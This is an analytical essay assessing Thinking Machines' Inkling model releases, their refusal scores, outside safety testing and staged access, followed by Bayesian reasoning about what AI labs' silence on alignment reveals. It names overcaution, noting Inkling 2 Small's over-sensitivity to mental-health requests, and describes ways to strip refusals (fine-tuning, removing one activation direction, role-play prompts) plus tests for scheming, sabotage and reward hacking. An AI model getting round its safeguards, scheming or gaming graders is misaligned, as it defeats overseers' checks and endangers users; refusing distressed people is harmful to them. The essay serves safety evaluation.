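| Publish often | Met | Posts, papers and code since September 2025, though with a gap of more than six months on the research blog |
| Share code that helps alignment research | Met | The Tinker Cookbook is open source, and safety researchers have used Tinker since before its launch |
| Share datasets | Not yet shown | The company's safety posts and grants offer none |
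| Share model specifications | Not yet shown | The company has a specification but hasn't included it in its safety posts |
| Share safety practice with industry | Partly met | It has described its approach, but not in enough detail to repeat |
| Prevent misuse while maximising users' freedom | Partly met | It tested its models before release, but can't control them afterwards |

The unpublished model specification would be the easiest gap to close. According to the release policy, an outside firm, Scale AI, tested Inkling for violations of "our model spec", so the document exists. If the company published it, outsiders could use the method Schulman helped develop to look for contradictions. The company's objection to a single specification for everyone is no reason to keep its own private, since customers who want to change a model's values need to know what those values are.

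The release policy describes the kinds of test the company ran and explains why it favours opening access in stages. The company calls it "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard". Another laboratory could copy the list of tests, but it wouldn't know from the policy what result should stop a release.

The promise to prevent misuse while giving users freedom is the hardest to judge, because the two goals conflict more as models become more capable. Users have the most freedom when they can download and retrain a model, but the company then has the least power to prevent misuse. The company accepts that anyone can train the refusals out of an open model, so whether it keeps its promise depends mainly on whether the model could do serious harm without those refusals. The company has to find that out before it releases the weights.

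## How the Inkling models were tested for safety and released

If people find a trick that makes an AI model explain how to build a bomb, a company that only sells online access to the model can retrain it, filter its answers or close accounts. Thinking Machines gave up that control over its Inkling models when it published their weights, because it can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. People can also easily share those copies. xlr8harder's *Inkling*, for instance, is a duplicate of the first model that an unrelated user uploaded to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

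People who have the weights can also retrain them. *Inkling*, Thinking Machines' announcement of the first Inkling model, shows the model writing and running a training job that taught it to answer without the letter "e". The job took about 27 minutes. Similar training could remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of refusals applies only to the version the company released.

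### The argument for releasing the weights

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July, then explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Like the company's essay, the policy starts from the concern that a few laboratories will control AI. Thinking Machines adds that every model carries its developers' assumptions and biases, which other people can inspect and revise when the weights are open.

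Releasing the weights helps people revise the models, since they can fine-tune them. It helps less with inspection, because the weights are billions of numbers that don't show which data or rules produced them. The documents that could supply this information are thin. In *Inkling*, a note on his software blog, Willison (2026) found the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. He found "almost nothing of interest" in the separate document on training data.

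The company also has a commercial reason to favour openness. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) described its bet that businesses care less about having the smartest general model than about having one they can make their own. The company earns money if its public argument is right, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

As an example of misuse risk, the policy cites a competitor's model. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Defenders could use such a model to repair software before anyone exploited it, but attackers could use it against the many systems not yet repaired. Thinking Machines doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger. It concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately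 is unsafe and that at each step a developer should choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It has yet to decide how much evidence is enough, how uncertainty should affect the decision, and what should pause a release.

### The standard for the first two models

For Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether the models' ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

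The published scores support the claim that Inkling was not the strongest open model. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that it solved 63.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while the open model GLM 5.2 solved 82.7%. A criminal who wanted a free coding model in July could have chosen a stronger one. This is indirect evidence, though, because a model can be weaker at coding overall and stronger in some narrow dangerous subject.

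If every developer compares its model with those already released, each release raises the baseline for the next. Many small increases in risk, none of them material, could add up to a large one without anyone asking whether the total is acceptable. The company partly concedes this problem, writing that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier.

### How often the models refuse harmful requests

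The only safety scores in the July model cards come from two refusal tests. One of them, StrongREJECT, uses plainly harmful requests. It no longer distinguishes between current models, because all nine in Inkling's card scored between 98.0% and 99.8%.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It contains 500 prompts that experts wrote to get past a model's safeguards, each with its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions for judging the answer. Because a model that refused everything would do perfectly on these prompts, a second set contains harmless look-alikes to catch models that refuse too much. In an invented example, the harmful prompt might disguise a request to spread a toxin through a ventilation system, and its look-alike might ask how engineers keep the air in an office clean.

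The table combines results from Inkling's card and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Higher is better in both columns.

| Model | Weights | Harmful prompts | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | 86.3% | 90.1% |
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | Open | 77.3% | 95.4% |
| Inkling-Small | Open | 71.6% | 96.9% |
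| GLM 5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Closed | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 65.2% | 98.0% |

At launch, the company said Inkling had the "strongest built-in safeguards" of the open models it had compared on FORTRESS. Inkling led Nemotron by 0.4 points on the harmful prompts, equivalent to two prompts out of 500. If each prompt counted as a pass or a fail, chance would typically move the score by about two points, so the two models were level. Inkling's real advantage was that it answered more of the harmless questions.

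The claim also depended on which models the company chose to compare. Two weeks later, its table for Inkling-Small included MiniMax M2.7, which did eight points better than Inkling on the harmful prompts and about six points worse on the harmless ones. A plain average of the two columns puts MiniMax slightly ahead, at 88.2 against 87.0. Inkling was still among the better open models on this test, which is a good result for a first release.

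Inkling-Small did worse than the larger Inkling model on the harmful prompts. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small closed model, scored almost 20 points higher than Inkling-Small while answering nearly as many harmless questions, so a small model can be much harder to trick and still be useful. The company released Inkling-Small anyway. It has published no minimum score for a release, and by its own reasoning a minimum would mean little, because people can train the refusals out of the model.

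According to both cards, the models sometimes comply with harmful requests phrased as role-play or indirectly. Thinking Machines recommends that developers add a separate program, such as Llama Guard, to screen the model's inputs and outputs. This helps a business that wants to protect its customers, but someone running a private copy for criminal purposes can leave the filter out.

### What the models can do without their refusals

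The fine-tuning study is therefore the most relevant experiment for an open release. Thinking Machines trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested these "helpful-only" variants on cyberattack skills and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a variant had done much better than the open models already available for download, publishing the weights would have given criminals new capabilities. According to the company, the variants gave no new help on these tasks and performed comparably to existing open models.

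The study addresses the right question with a sound design, but the company published no scores. It also named neither the tests nor the models it compared, so outsiders can't tell whether "comparable" means slightly worse or slightly better. As described, the training only taught the variants to comply, and the study doesn't measure how far a determined group could get by training a copy on the dangerous subject itself with its own data.

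The company's other internal tests have the same gap. They covered:

- what the models knew about dangerous subjects, and whether they could apply it in realistic settings;
- direct requests for harmful content, and harmful tasks in which the model could use tools;
- harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, as text, images and audio.

The company reported that both models were in line with other open models on all of these tests, again without giving figures. The last test matters because many of Inkling's competitors accept only text, so comparing refusals in text would miss a model that refused a written request but answered the same one spoken aloud. Separate results for each language or type of input would have been more informative than a general statement, since an average could hide a weakness in one language.

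As a result, the company has published its numbers for refusals but withheld those for dangerous abilities. It says refusals can't be treated as a lasting safeguard in an open model, and its argument for release depends on the results for dangerous abilities. It may have a good reason to withhold them, since a detailed account of which weapons questions a model answers well could help people who want to cause harm. But the company could publish overall scores with the names of the tests, or let the outside testers publish their scores.

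### The outside testers

Four organisations had access to Inkling before its release. Scale AI, whose staff also wrote FORTRESS, looked for violations of the company's model specification. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including those about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive, examined "loss-of-control behaviors".

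These are serious testers, and each covered a different subject. Thinking Machines reported all their findings in one sentence, writing that across the four areas they found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models and, "where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models'. The company did not disclose how long the testers had, whether they could fine-tune the model, or what they advised. Because the company chose the testers and summarised their findings itself, the sentence is much weaker evidence than a report under a tester's own name, though it is better than an internal test alone.

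Some open models avoid politically sensitive subjects. Cognition, an AI coding company, ran Inkling on its own test for propaganda and censorship, and according to Thinking Machines, the model strongly resisted censorship. The result matters to customers who want honest answers, though it has little to do with misuse.

### Tests of deception, sabotage and reward hacking

Most of the tests so far concern misuse, and a model can pass them and still be badly aligned. For example, it might refuse every request about weapons but tell a user that it has finished a job it abandoned.

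| Behaviour | Kind of problem | Who tested Inkling for it | Scores published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | Misuse | The company, Scale AI | Yes, for FORTRESS and StrongREJECT |
| Helping with weapons or hacking | Misuse | The company, FAR.AI | No |
| Harming vulnerable users | Partly alignment | The company, Handshake AI | No |
| Flattery and manipulation of users | Alignment | The company, with outside red-teamers | No |
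| Deception and sabotage | Alignment | The company, Apollo Research | No |
| Behaving differently when under test | Alignment | Apollo Research | No |
| Reward hacking | Alignment | Nobody, according to the July cards | No |

According to the cards, the company compared Inkling with leading public models on deception and sabotage and found it "materially below frontier capabilities". This comparison measured ability, and a model too weak to sabotage a project unnoticed could still tend to try. Apollo Research tested for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aim while appearing to cooperate, but the company's summary of the outside tests mentions only abilities and safeguards, not how often Inkling tried to deceive anyone.

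The difference matters more as models improve. A company that argues a model is safe because it is weak has to repeat the argument for every stronger model, and at some point the argument fails. Measuring the tendency gives the company something to work on before then.

Neither July card reports a test of reward hacking, but Thinking Machines tried to prevent it during training. It rewarded Inkling's long answers using a grader that checked them against a list of points a good answer should contain. The company warns that a model can cheat such a grader by including facts that might match the list, so it added a second grader that searched the web to verify each factual claim and penalised claims that failed. This addresses the over-optimisation that Schulman had measured at OpenAI. Thinking Machines wrote that the two graders together made the model more helpful and reduced false claims,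 but it gave no rate of reward hacking before or after.

The company did publish results for a narrower form of honesty, the calibration of the model's confidence. It trained Inkling on real questions whose answers had since become known, using proper scoring rules. These rules reward a forecaster most for stating its true belief. The Brier score, for example, is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If a model believes an event is 70% likely and says so, its expected score is

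$$0.7 \times (1-0.7)^2 + 0.3 \times (0-0.7)^2 = 0.21$$

If it exaggerates and says 100%, its expected score is 0.30, so it loses by overclaiming.

On ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events, Inkling scored 61.1 without web search, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and ahead of GPT-5.5 at 59.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 54.6. Higher scores are better, and the company tested a slightly different version from the one it released. Although Inkling was trained to forecast honestly, it did less well on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but lets a model admit ignorance without penalty. Inkling scored 2.1, compared with 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 40 for Claude Fable 5. Inkling-Small scored −9.0, which means it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

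Thinking Machines also said it was still studying how customers' fine-tuning affects safety behaviour. It is selling fine-tuning before it has published an answer to that question, which is one of the main ones about fine-tuning. It offers grants to outside researchers to work on the same question and on reward hacking.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If people can remove an open model's refusals, a model that never learned the dangerous material would be safer. Thinking Machines proposes to look for ways to separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, though many people assume that the two rise together. The company hypothesizes that some dangerous abilities depend on specific facts that a model learns from particular documents. Much of biology works like this, because laboratory protocols depend on conditions and reagents that people found by experiment and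 that a model can't easily deduce. A developer could remove documents containing such facts before training.

The policy's main evidence is work by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who filtered documents on dangerous subjects out of a model's pretraining data. The model did worse on tests of harmful abilities but kept its unrelated abilities. The company calls this an early result. It cautions that a model that reasons well might work out what its developers had filtered, and that dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary technical knowledge.

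The second objection is hardest to answer in cybersecurity. A programmer who understands why a piece of code is faulty has learned most of what an attacker needs, so filtering out attacks would probably leave much of the ability intact. Thinking Machines wants its models to be good at coding, which limits how far it can apply the idea in cybersecurity, the field its own example of misuse comes from.

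It's unclear whether Inkling benefited from any of this. According to its model card, preparing the training data "may include" filtering to advance safety. That wording would be true whether the company filtered carefully or did no safety filtering at all.

### Opening access in stages

The last part of the policy concerns the world the model enters. If banks and hospitals can repair their systems before attackers have a powerful tool, releasing the tool does less harm. But defenders learn what to prepare for by working with capable models, and every extension of access also lets in people who might misuse them. Thinking Machines therefore proposes to widen access in stages. Each stage has its own purpose:

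1. A few defenders get to use the model early, so that they can find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations access first.
2. Vetted defenders may fine-tune it. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software faults. OpenAI fine-tuned its open gpt-oss models into filters that check content against a written policy.
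3. Vetted safety researchers can study the inside of the model. Researchers working with open weights discovered that changing a single direction in a model's internal activity can remove its refusals.
4. The public uses the model on the company's servers, where the company can watch for patterns of misuse.

The company releases weights only after these stages, if at all. It wrote that it may hold a model back until defences improve. That is sensible because the company can't take weights back once it has released them.

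The examples show that each kind of access can be useful, but they come from other organisations. The policy includes no case in which a staged release by Thinking Machines led a defender to fix something. So far, the company has mainly contributed Tinker and the safety grants. Tinker fits the scheme well because customers can do much of what they could do with the weights, while the company can monitor them and cut them off. The company acknowledges that this also allows more misuse than ordinary access to a finished model.

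The first Inkling did not go through these public stages. After the outside tests, Thinking Machines opened access on Tinker and published the weights on the same day. Its policy, which was not yet public, would probably have allowed this because stronger open models already existed.

### Whether the acceptable-use policy binds anyone

Thinking Machines publishes an acceptable-use policy for its models. The Hugging Face page for *Inkling-NVFP4*, its compressed version of Inkling, links to the policy beside the licence. That licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the material for any purpose. The policy is a separate document, and the operator of the independent copy on Hugging Face states that it is neither part of the licence nor a condition for downloading or using that copy.

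This is the operator's reading, not a court's, but it fits the text of the licence. A person who downloads the weights from such a copy has made no agreement with Thinking Machines. The company's rules can bind people who sign up for Tinker, because they accept its terms. Customers of other companies that run the model have to accept those companies' terms. NVIDIA's *Inkling* describes NVIDIA's own terms for the version it hosts, while Vercel's *Inkling Small* makes use subject to Thinking Machines' terms. Hosting matters because few people can run the first model themselves, as its compressed form needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory.

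A stricter licence would have let the company sue a business that misused the model, but it would have done little to stop criminals, who already ignore laws with heavier penalties. In practice, the acceptable-use policy guides people who want to comply, and protection against everyone else has to come from the decision about whether to release the model.

### Inkling 2 Small and the planned week of closed weights

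The second generation was the best test of the staged approach. On 5 November 2026, Thinking Machines made Inkling 2 Small available on Tinker with closed weights, citing its policy (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). It planned to publish the weights under Apache 2.0 the following week, once outside safety testing and red-teaming were complete.

The model came much closer to the leading models than its predecessors had. The company compared it with four competitors on six coding and research tests, and it came second in four and third in two. On DeepSWE it scored 72.1%, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 77.0%. The company also reported a score of 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* had reported 41 for Inkling and 40 for Inkling-Small in the summer, but those scores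 used an older version of the index, so the lower number doesn't mean that the new model is weaker.

The July argument was that a new open model probably adds little risk when several others are clearly better. That is harder to argue when the models are closer in ability. Inkling 2 Small was still behind the best open competitor on most of these tests, but it was ahead of others, and its gains were largest in long autonomous tasks, where deception or sabotage would matter more. Thinking Machines had also changed its training so that, for many coding tasks, a grader judged how the model approached the problem as well as whether the code passed its tests. This could discourage a model from writing code that merely satisfies the tests, though the company described the change as an improvement in coding.

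The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* listed weaknesses that the company had acknowledged. One was "heightened sensitivity" to requests about mental health and user safety, which probably means the model is too cautious with people who raise these subjects. This can harm someone in distress if the model refuses to help. The model also sometimes chose the wrong tool when it had many to choose from.

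As the policy promised, the company could still withdraw the model during the closed period if the testers found something serious. Otherwise, it followed a shortened version of the plan. It opened sampling and fine-tuning together to Tinker's customers generally, without a first stage for selected defenders. The closed period lasted a week, which is very little time for an outside organisation to find a weakness and repair its systems. Users of OpenCode, a coding tool, had already tried early versions under the name Fledge-Alpha, in what the company described as a test of coding performance. The week therefore served mainly to let the testers finish.

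It is unconfirmed whether the weights came out on schedule. By 20 November the company had turned to a smaller related model, Inkling 2 Mini. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) describes it as having about 26 billion stored parameters and running some of its layers three times so that it behaves like a larger model. Thinking Machines' standard is whether a release makes harmful abilities easier to access, and that concern is greater for a model designed to run on people's own machines than for one that needs a rack of processors.

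### How much the delays reveal

Inkling-Small is the clearest case of the company holding back a release. Thinking Machines previewed the model on 15 July, while testing was still under way, and said it would release the weights when testing was complete. Its *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) announced them on 30 July. Two weeks is a significant delay in a field where competitors release models every month, and a company that didn't care about testing could have published both sets of weights together. But the testing may have covered performance as well as safety, and smaller models often follow larger ones for ordinary engineering reasons.

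The company said publicly that it would not release the weights of Inkling 2 Small until outside safety tests were done. This is stronger evidence that safety was a priority, because the tests were part of the schedule and skipping them would have been easy to notice. The company also named the release week before the tests were over. It evidently expected the model to pass, and announcing a date creates pressure to keep it.

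Thinking Machines' July cards and release policy don't describe any test result that delayed a release or changed a model. The cards mention that the company "applied mitigations to reduce risks before release", which could refer to such a change, but they don't identify the mitigations or the findings behind them. A company whose models were no riskier than existing ones would have had no reason to cancel a release, so the absence of a cancellation isn't evidence of carelessness, but it does mean that the safety team's authority to stop a release hasn't been publicly tested. The July decisions were relatively easy because better open models were already available. The choice will be harder when Thinking Machines' own model is the strongest that anyone can download, and its promised framework of stop conditions would be most useful if published before then.

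## What silence can and cannot tell an outsider

Thinking Machines publishes much more safety work than SSI. This is evidence that it gives alignment higher priority only if a company that prioritizes alignment is less likely to stay silent than one that doesn't.

### How a missing paper changes a belief

Let *H* be the hypothesis that a lab gives alignment priority, and let *n* be the observation that the lab has published no alignment papers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives

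$$\frac{P(H \mid n)}{P(\neg H \mid n)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(n \mid H)}{P(n \mid \neg H)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the lab prioritises alignment given its silence. They equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of silence if the lab prioritises alignment divided by the probability of silence if it doesn't. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

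The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose an outsider starts out 60% confident that a lab prioritises alignment, which is odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

Suppose an outsider puts the probability that a secretive lab prioritises alignment at 0.6. The lab has a 5% chance of publishing alignment work anyway if it prioritises the subject, and a 1% chance if it doesn't, so the probability of seeing no alignment papers is 0.95 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. If no papers appear, the posterior odds are 1.5 × 0.95 / 0.99 ≈ 1.44, and the outsider's belief falls only from 0.6 to 1.44 / 2.44, or about 0.59.

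Suppose a lab regularly publishes research on making models more capable but nothing on alignment. Since it is willing to publish, some alignment work would probably have come out too if the lab prioritised it. If the probability of no alignment papers is 0.30 when the lab prioritises alignment and 0.80 when it doesn't, the posterior odds are 1.5 × 0.30 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56. The probability that the lab prioritises alignment therefore drops from 0.60 to about 0.36.

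The outsider's starting belief matters a great deal:

| Starting belief | After silence from a lab that publishes nothing | After silence on alignment from a lab that publishes capability work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

For the secretive lab, the exact probabilities of publishing nothing about alignment hardly matter. If the probability is above 0.9 whether or not the lab prioritises alignment, the ratio between the two must lie between 0.9 and 1.11, so a belief of 0.6 that it does would stay between 0.574 and 0.625. The exact probabilities matter much more for the lab that publishes capability work. If a lab that prioritised alignment had a 0.50 chance of publishing nothing about it, instead of 0.30, the belief would fall to 0.48. At 0.70, it would fall only to 0.57. Two people who disagree about such a lab may just disagree about how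 eager a safety-minded company would be to publish.

The argument from ignorance treats a lack of evidence for a claim as a reason to doubt it. Logic textbooks often list it as a fallacy, but Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, defend some versions as legitimate and regard the textbook examples as weak rather than unsound. Similarly, a secretive lab's silence about alignment work is a reason to doubt that it is doing any, but a very weak one.

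Silence also can't count as a sign of good work just because the lab's admirers expect secrecy. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* criticises a similar argument by Earl Warren, who claimed during the Second World War that the absence of sabotage confirmed the existence of a hidden enemy network, or "fifth column", in the United States. Yudkowsky replied that such a network might delay its sabotage, but that an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no network. An admirer of SSI could avoid this mistake by arguing that labs worried about safety are more secretive than others. That is possible, but even if the two probabilities for the secretive lab were swapped, the belief would rise only to 0.61.

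People seem to consider a speaker's motives, knowledge and freedom to lie when they interpret silence. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, asked 325 British adults to judge a fictional government's tax reform after hearing that a politician had ignored a question about it. Participants took the silence as bad news when the politician had a motive to report success. They drew a stronger conclusion if the politician was the finance minister, who would know the answer, and if the question came in parliament, where lying was illegal. The paper's Bayesian model explained about 98% of the variation in average answers across eight scenarios.

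Like the finance minister, an AI company knows the answer and would like to report success. But the model includes only two reasons for silence, ignorance and reluctance to lie. A company may also refuse to discuss any of its research, in which case its silence about alignment means much less.

### Where the two companies fall

SSI keeps almost everything secret and has released no model, product or paper since June 2024. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, puts the chance that SSI will release or announce anything in 2026 at 8%, down from 38% in August. Silence would count most against SSI if only a company that prioritised alignment would ever announce anything. Even on that assumption, a 2026 without an announcement would lower a 60% probability that SSI prioritises alignment only to about 57%.

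A longer silence could tell an outsider more. FutureSearch gives a 42% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028, so by then a lab that prioritised alignment might well have behaved differently from one that didn't. This is one forecaster's estimate, and its page cites Sutskever's interview with Patel as a sign that SSI might release something, but dates the interview to July 2026, eight months too late.

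Choosing to publish nothing could itself be a bad sign, though the choice isn't rare among young AI laboratories. According to Singh, The Economist counted 29 that researchers had founded within two years, and only slightly more than half had published any code. If 40% of labs that prioritise alignment choose complete secrecy, against 50% of the others, then taking that choice into account lowers the outsider's belief about SSI from 0.59 to 0.54.

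Until July 2026, Thinking Machines was closer to the lab that publishes only capability work. It listed four research posts from 2025, all about how to train or run models. Suppose a lab that prioritises alignment would devote a quarter of its posts to the subject, and any other lab one in twenty. The chance that none of four posts would be about alignment is then 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32 for a lab that prioritises alignment and 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 for any other lab, almost the same as the 0.30 and 0.80 used above.

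The next table updates the belief as each new piece of evidence came out. The likelihood ratios are again illustrative.

| What Thinking Machines or its staff published | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.60 |
| Four posts on training and running models (autumn 2025) | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| The model-specification study that Schulman co-wrote (October 2025) | 1.5 | 0.47 |
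| A fifth post, on live conversation (May 2026) | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Safety tests, release policy and safety grants (July–August 2026) | 1.27 | 0.47 |

The specification study gets a modest ratio because most of its authors worked elsewhere. The material from July and August gets a smaller one because any company that releases an open model has reasons to publish some safety results, if only to reassure business customers. The ratio of 1.27 assumes that a company that prioritised alignment would publish such material 95% of the time, and one that didn't would publish it 75% of the time. The ratios for the blog posts are probably too harsh because they assume the company chose each post's subject independently, while a new company's early posts tend to be about whatever it is building.

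Thinking Machines has published much more than SSI but has a lower figure, 0.47 against 0.54 to 0.59, because of the starting point. An outsider who began at 0.3 would still be near 0.3 after SSI's two and a half years, so SSI's admirers and critics can both keep the opinions they started with. The figure for Thinking Machines depends more on what the company has done. Ranking companies by these numbers would reward them for publishing nothing and discourage them from releasing the material that lets outsiders judge them.

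Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, rejects the view that missing evidence counts only when people strongly expected to find it, because scientists who study the distant past rely on missing evidence even when they had little hope of finding any. He thinks such arguments are justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. Outsiders could likewise treat SSI's silence as a reason to ask whether it hires alignment researchers and whether anyone there can stop a training run, since the answers would be far more informative about SSI than another year without a paper.

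### Reading publication as proof of priority

Outsiders can also overestimate how much priority a company gives alignment research if they judge by what it publishes. OpenAI's Superalignment team published its weak-to-strong paper in December 2023 while, by several accounts, the company was refusing the team's requests for computing power.

Selective publication creates a similar problem, because a company can run many tests and publish only the flattering results. Suppose it runs five independent safety tests, and an average model has a one-in-five chance of looking impressive on each. The chance of at least one impressive result is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so one such result is weak evidence that the model is unusually safe. Outsiders also need to know which tests the company ran but didn't report. Thinking Machines gave figures for only a few of its tests, but they included Inkling-Small's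 weaker score on refusals. That score is slightly better evidence than a good one, because a company publishing only flattering results would have left it out.

Safety work can also serve a product. Thinking Machines' release policy includes hosted fine-tuning, the service Tinker sells, as one of its stages, and the company's safety grants pay for computing on Tinker. The results will help the company learn whether its customers' training makes models unsafe, which it needs to know to sell the service.

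Safety work isn't worse for helping to sell a product, and a team that does such work may be more likely to keep its budget than one that depends on the founders' goodwill. But the work reveals little about what the company would do if safety and sales conflicted. Some of the grant topics come closer to a conflict. Thinking Machines invites research on safeguards that survive later training, which could make a model harder to customise, and it welcomes results showing that such safeguards are impossible. An impossibility result would weaken the case for releasing powerful open models, so inviting one is better evidence of sincerity than reporting another refusal score.

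If Thinking Machines cancelled a release because of a safety test, that would be stronger evidence. If a company that prioritised alignment were four times as likely to do this as one that didn't, the estimated probability that Thinking Machines prioritises alignment would rise from 0.47 to about 0.78. That is a much larger increase than all the material from July and August produced.

### The case for keeping alignment research secret

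Sutskever had argued for secrecy well before he founded SSI. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with essentially no information about its training data, hardware or methods, although its founders had promised in 2015 to collaborate freely with others. In The Verge's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent asked him why the company had changed its approach. "Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever answered. He expected that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

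He gave two reasons. The first was competition, since GPT-4 had been hard to develop and many companies wanted to do the same. The second was that models would eventually be powerful enough for someone to easily do great harm with them, but he said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he acknowledged that openness prevents power from concentrating in the hands of those who build AI, but still thought it would be irresponsible to open-source powerful future models.

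In both remarks, Sutskever was discussing models and how companies build them, and he did not argue for hiding alignment research. Nine months after the Verge interview he co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, so at OpenAI he could keep models secret and still publish alignment results. SSI has not made that distinction in practice.

The fullest argument for secret alignment research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Yudkowsky that has worked on alignment longer than any of these companies. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, published that November, executive director Nate Soares announced that most of its results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them. His and Sutskever's arguments for secrecy rest on three premises.

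**Alignment results can speed up capabilities.** Soares compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the upper and lower limits of a calculation's error, makes computation more trustworthy but can't be used to build a faster computer. Probability theory doesn't by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. An alignment insight could resemble either one, and it might take years to find out which.

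At least some alignment work also advances capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, helped make ChatGPT a successful product. This may apply especially to SSI, since Sutskever believes that better generalization could help with both alignment and capabilities. But it can't justify keeping everything secret. Soares wrote that if results resembled interval arithmetic, MIRI should distribute them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them. The study of contradictions in model specifications should also be shared, because finding a contradiction in a company's rules doesn't make a competitor's model more powerful.

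Soares added that the danger is smaller if powerful AI is close, because new theory would have little time to influence how companies build it. He was writing about abstract work that few companies would have known how to use. SSI's research is probably much closer to what its rivals are building, so SSI can take less reassurance from a short timeline.

Rivals copy what a lab publishes. Sutskever told Vincent that training data "is technology", and that OpenAI kept it secret for the same reason it kept the size of its models secret. The risk of copying is a clear reason for a company to keep capability research secret, but it is a reason to publish alignment research, because a competitor that copies a good safety method becomes safer.

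A defender could reply that a safer lab must stay in the lead, and that sharing anything useful helps less careful rivals catch up. This argument works only if the lab is safer than its rivals, which outsiders can't confirm while the lab keeps its safety work secret. Other labs have the same difficulty. In November 2026, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors had comparable standards.

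**A small team saves effort by staying quiet.** Soares thought early research was too confused to be worth explaining. He compared it to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, whose discoveries became easy for others to use only after James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Researchers at MIRI had also held back from ideas that might be dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside.

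A company with about 50 employees would plausibly rather do research than write papers. But when MIRI chose to withhold research, it expected less useful feedback from outside researchers and accepted that donors would find it harder to judge whether its work deserved support. It also noted that the longer it waited to release a result, the more likely others were to duplicate the work.

All three premises also depend on the knowledge reaching whoever builds the first superintelligent system. MIRI did not plan to build one and wrote that it would eventually have to share its findings. SSI does plan to build one, so it could use its own discoveries without publishing them. But if a competitor builds one first, an alignment method that only SSI knows will not help unless SSI shares it in time. SSI hasn't said publicly whether it would.

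### What sharing would add

The main argument for openness is that other people find mistakes. Sutskever himself saw "merit" in the claim that open-sourcing helps develop safeguards, since more people studying the models would learn more about them. OpenAI's answer was to give selected academic and research institutions access. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic told Vincent that people also needed to know what a model had learned from. He said he wouldn't trust a self-driving car that hadn't been trained on snow.

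Thinking Machines' release policy credits outside researchers with access to open weights with showing how shallow refusal safeguards are. They found that much of a model's tendency to refuse depends on the first few words of its answer, so an attacker who gets past those words may get the rest. A company that studied its own model in secret might have found this too, but its competitors would not have known to look for the same weakness.

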